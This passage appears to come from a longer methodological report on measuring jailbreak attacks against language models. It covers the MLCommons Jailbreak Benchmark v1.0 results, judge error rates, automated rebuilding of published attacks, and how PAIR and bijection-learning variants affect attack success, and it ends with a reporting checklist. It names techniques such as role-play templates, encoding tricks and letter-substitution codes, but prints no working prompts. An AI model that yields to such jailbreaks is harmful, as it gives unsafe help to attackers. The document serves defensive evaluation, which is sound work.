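MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes how it works:

1. The team started with about 12,000 harmful prompts that MLCommons had already published for an ordinary safety test, and ran them on 12 systems. It kept prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two systems, and favoured those that most systems handled safely. Two people then picked 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards, which made 264 "seed" prompts.
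2. The team took 12 jailbreak techniques from papers, practitioners and community submissions. It tried different settings for each on about 15 other prompts and three development models, and kept the settings with the highest ASR.
3. It sent the seeds to eight open-weight systems, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each seed went in unaltered and then again in jailbreak form.
4. A group of language models judged the responses. The judges couldn't handle the responses to one of the attacks, so the results cover 11.

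The main score is the resilience gap:

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

It equals the attack gain, since a fall in safe responses is a rise in unsafe ones. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. These are some of the results by hazard:

| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
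| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Under attack, the 11 hazards have similar rates of unsafe answers, between about 15% and 23%. The unattacked runs show that the jailbreaks had most of their effect on requests that the systems normally refuse. But the unattacked rates are based on only 192 responses per hazard (24 seeds on each of eight systems), so a rate of 1.56% is three unsafe answers.

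The 7.57-point gap is also an average over very different systems. The three in the smaller size class had a mean gap of about 21 points, while the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Weighted by real use, the gap would be about 4 points if 80% of use involved systems like the larger ones, and about 17 if 80% involved systems like the smaller ones. The benchmark weights every system equally, which is reasonable for a comparison but doesn't estimate harm in use.

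Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. MLCommons offers several explanations and says that its data can't separate them. A system may recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse, or it may fail to understand the disguised request. The judge may also fail to understand a disguised answer. Chance may contribute too, because each system's unsafe-response rate without attack comes from 264 responses, so a rate of 11% is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction.

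To find out why a disguised attack failed, a tester could put harmless requests into the same disguises. A system that refuses to give a pancake recipe inside a jailbreak template is reacting to the template, and one that replies with nonsense hasn't understood the request. A system that gives the recipe but refuses the harmful version has understood both and is refusing the harm. People would still have to read some of the disguised answers to check the judge's verdicts.

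### How judge errors affect the gap

MLCommons tested its judge on 859 responses with human labels. Nine people labelled the first 40, and one person labelled each of the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, so the judge's error rates on it are unknown. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and an even larger share of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but this judge flagged only 18.65% of the responses under attack. The labelled responses came from 15 seeds and 10 attacks, and were probably harder to judge than most responses in the benchmark.

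Subtracting one rate from the other cancels some judge error, but only if the judge errs equally often on attacked and unattacked responses. Suppose a system never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its ordinary responses and 12% of its responses to jailbreaks, which are often in odd formats. The system would appear to have a resilience gap of 7 points, almost as large as the benchmark's average, without any real change in behaviour. A benchmark that reports a gap should therefore publish the judge's error rates for attacked and unattacked responses separately.

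### What the benchmark can show about persistence

The benchmark is partly a transfer test, because the team tuned the attacks on three development models and then ran them unchanged on eight systems. One of the eight, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also a development model, so its gap may be too high. MLCommons doesn't publish the attacks' ASR on the development models, so outsiders can't calculate retention. It also withholds each system's results by attack category. Role-play and template attacks had an average ASR of 35.7%, and several categories, including encoding tricks, averaged between 12.0% and 14.9%, but readers can't tell whether any one attack worked on all eight systems or only two.

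Keeping the attack set secret makes it more useful for measuring persistence over time. If MLCommons runs the same prompts on next year's models and the ASR falls, the fall can't be due to developers training on those exact prompts. It may still be due to training on the seeds, which are public, or on the published techniques behind the attacks. Outsiders have to trust that the prompts are good, although MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors.

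Secrecy also limits which systems a tester can include. Sending a private attack to a company's service gives the company a copy. This was one reason MLCommons tested only open-weight systems, which it could run under its own data-retention rules. A tester who wants to include commercial chatbots should assume that each private attack loses some of its secrecy the first time it is run, and should keep some attacks unused in reserve.

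The attacks are single-turn, with one message and no earlier conversation, so the results can't show whether a jailbreak survives a long chat, a different system prompt or a company's filters. They also don't cover people who adapt. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack defended models over several messages. These attackers succeeded on more than 70% of requests, against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates under automated single-turn attacks. The comparison changes both the attacker and the number of messages, but either change is enough to make a low single-turn score a poor guarantee of robustness.

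MLCommons had reported a gap of 19.8 points in version 0.5. The team changed the systems, seeds, attacks and judge between versions, so the fall to 7.57 doesn't mean that models have become safer. The 21-point gap for the smaller systems is close to the old figure, which suggests that the mix of systems explains much of the difference. Running version 0.5 on the new systems would have tested this.

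### Rebuilding published attacks

A benchmark that includes published attacks also depends on someone rebuilding them correctly, as the car-park researchers had to do. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) automates this work for jailbreaks. One language model reads the attack's paper and writes a plan, another writes the program, and a third checks the program against the plan. This takes 28 minutes per attack on average.

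One study rebuilt 30 attacks, with access to the original code for 22, and ran each on a model from the attack's own paper, in settings as close as possible to the published ones. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones on average, but individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points, and six attacks were off by more than 10. Because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the 0.26-point average, the 5.7-point average is a better guide to how far to trust a single rebuilt attack.

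The procedure also raises the average, because the researchers ran an extra repair step on attacks that came out more than 10 points too weak but had no such step for attacks that came out too strong. Without the repairs, the average would have been about 2 points lower. For five attacks, versions built from the paper alone had an average ASR of 66.5%, compared with 86.3% for versions built with the original code and 77.0% in the papers. An attack rebuilt from the paper alone may therefore score poorly even if the original attack is strong.

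Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one judge. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average ASR, at 9.1%, and half of the attacks never worked on it. But Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and RTS 51%. A benchmark that drew 11 of these 30 attacks at random would miss both 39% of the time and make the model look very robust. A tester should therefore publish the highest ASR for any single attack next to the average, and choose many kinds of attack. This comparison mixes fixed and remade attacks, because some of the 30 refine their prompts against each target and others don't.

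### Variant sensitivity and union coverage

Most jailbreak methods have settings, such as which instructions to use or how many rounds of rewriting to allow, and papers often report only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, proposed in May 2026 that researchers report every variant they tried, along with two measures:

$$\text{variant sensitivity} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

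$$\text{union coverage} = \frac{\text{requests that at least one variant broke}}{\text{all requests}}$$

Variant sensitivity is 0 if every variant works equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union coverage describes an attacker who tries all the variants on each request.

The experiment tested two attacks on 100 harmful requests. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request for up to three rounds, following one of three sets of instructions. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target model a code in which some letters stand for others, then sends the request in that code.

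| Attack and target | Variants | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The last row is the most worrying for a defender. Reporting only the best variant would give an ASR of 17%, but an attacker who tried all 36 variants would break 43 of the 100 requests.

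Variant sensitivity depends on which variants the tester includes. On Mistral 7B, bijection learning succeeds mostly with the six variants that leave all 26 letters unchanged. These six have a mean ASR of 65.7% and a variant sensitivity of 0.19, compared with a sensitivity of 0.80 for all 36 variants. Adding variants that don't work raises the figure, so it means little without the full list.

Those six variants also show why a benchmark needs a test without the attack. The best variant used a code that leaves every letter unchanged, so it sent the request in plain text after one teaching example. Maple and colleagues don't report how often Mistral 7B answers the unaltered requests. If it answers most of them, the 81% is mainly the model's ordinary failure rate.

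Union coverage rises with the number of tries, even if the variants are no different from each other. Trying 36 variants gives the attacker 36 chances at each request and the judge 36 chances to raise a false alarm. A tester should compare union coverage with that of two controls, the best variant sent 36 times and the unaltered request sent 36 times. Using different variants helps only if their union coverage is higher than that of both controls.

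Maple and colleagues argue for reporting the other variants' results as well as the best ASR, because no single variant reaches all the requests that the variants reach together. They add that this takes little extra work, since researchers usually run many variants already to find the best one. They are responding to the objection that the best ASR is what matters, since an attacker will use the best variant, and they agree that it is worth reporting.

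### An invented score sheet

Suppose a thief designs a sticker that stops self-checkout cameras from recognising a bottle of wine. It works 80% of the time in the thief's kitchen. A tester tries the same sticker in three shop conditions and records how often the checkout fails to recognise a bottle without a sticker. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Share of use | Failure with sticker | Failure without sticker | Attack gain |
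|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright shop, clean camera | 50% | 70% | 2% | 68 points |
| Dim shop, clean camera | 30% | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| Dirty camera | 20% | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

The weighted ASR, or persistence, is 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 44%. With the same weights, the failure rate without the sticker is 7.2%, so the attack gain is 36.8 percentage points. Retention is 44/80 = 55%, and the highest ASR in any single condition is 70%.

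| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| How often will a bottle with this sticker get past a checkout in ordinary use? | Persistence, 44% |
| How much of that does the sticker cause? | Attack gain, 36.8 points |
| How well did the laboratory result carry over to the shops? | Retention, 55% |
| What if the thief can choose the shop? | Highest single condition, 70% |
| Could a thief make a better sticker? | None of these; it needs a remade attack |

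The raw failure rate is three times as high with a dirty camera as in a dim shop, but the sticker adds about the same amount to the rate in both conditions. Where cameras are dirty, cleaning them would probably prevent more failures than any defence against stickers.

Retention has the same problem, because the 44% includes failures that would have happened anyway. If the checkout also fails on 2% of plain bottles in the thief's kitchen, the sticker's gain there is 78 points, and it keeps 36.8/78, or 47%, of that gain.

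The sticker hardly works in the dark, so the shop might decide to dim its lights. It should first run the remade track, which tests stickers the thief has redesigned for each condition. If the new stickers work 75%, 60% and 50% of the time, the weighted ASR is 65.5%, and dimming the lights protects the shop only until the thief prints another sticker.

None of these figures measures how bad a successful attack is. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that partly does this for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it covers, and how easy it is to find and use. A jailbreak with low persistence could still score high on capability.

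### How many tries are enough

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still work sometimes. The 95% upper limit is the success rate $p$ at which $n$ independent tries would all fail 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tries, all of them failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For 30 tries or more, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer. These are one-sided limits. Many statistics programs give two-sided intervals, whose upper ends are 71% for three tries and 12% for 30, so the tester should state which kind the report uses.

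FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of its 1,500 attacks per model at random, so the same formula applies to those. If none of the 1,000 is a universal jailbreak, at most about 0.3% of such random combinations are. An attacker who could automate the search might therefore still find one after a few hundred more attempts. The limit also doesn't cover attacks outside FAR.AI's list of techniques.

The tries must be independent samples of whatever the success rate describes. Thirty responses to one request bound the success rate for that request, but not for others. MLCommons has 24 seed prompts per hazard, and turning each into 11 attacks gives 264 attacks but still only 24 separate requests. Results also vary more when the prompt set is small. Monteuuis and colleagues used ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the ASR by 10 points, and with one attack and judge the ASR varied by 50 points between random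 seeds.

In a grid of 100 conditions, about five of the 95% limits could be too low by chance, so a tester should repeat a surprising condition before singling it out.

When both runs use the same inputs, comparing the results input by input can give the tester more information from the same number of tries. Suppose a system fails on 30 of 100 requests with the attack and on 20 without it. If the 20 are all among the 30, ten requests failed only with the attack and none failed only without it, a split that would happen by chance only 0.2% of the time. If only ten requests fail in both runs, 20 failed only with the attack and ten failed only without it, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time. The evidence is much weaker in the second case, but readers can't see this if the tester publishes only the totals, which are the same in both.

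### Reporting checklist

1. Attacker: the goal, access, perturbation budget and number of tries, and whether the attacker or the defender acts last.
2. Attack: whether it is fixed or remade, and the hours, queries and money that went into it.
3. Reference condition: where the attacker made the attack, and its success rate there on a fresh run.
4. Conditions: the full list, their shares of use, the source of the shares, which ones the attacker can choose, and which ones the tester held out.
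5. Success: the outcome that counts, the deadline for it, and whether the rate counts requests, responses or whole uses of the product.
6. Results for each condition: the number of independent trials, the failure rates with and without the attack, the gain and the confidence limits.
7. Summary figures: persistence, retention, attack gain and the highest single condition, with the remade attack's results beside them.
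8. Variants: every setting tried, the best and mean ASR, variant sensitivity, and union coverage next to controls with the same number of tries.
9. Judge: its version and settings, and its error rates against human labels, separately for attacked and unattacked responses.
10. Harmless inputs: how many the system blocked or got wrong.
11. Dates and versions: the model, the surrounding software and the benchmark, with results from the previous release on the same systems.
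12. Secrecy: which attacks are private, who can inspect them, and which companies have already received them as inputs.
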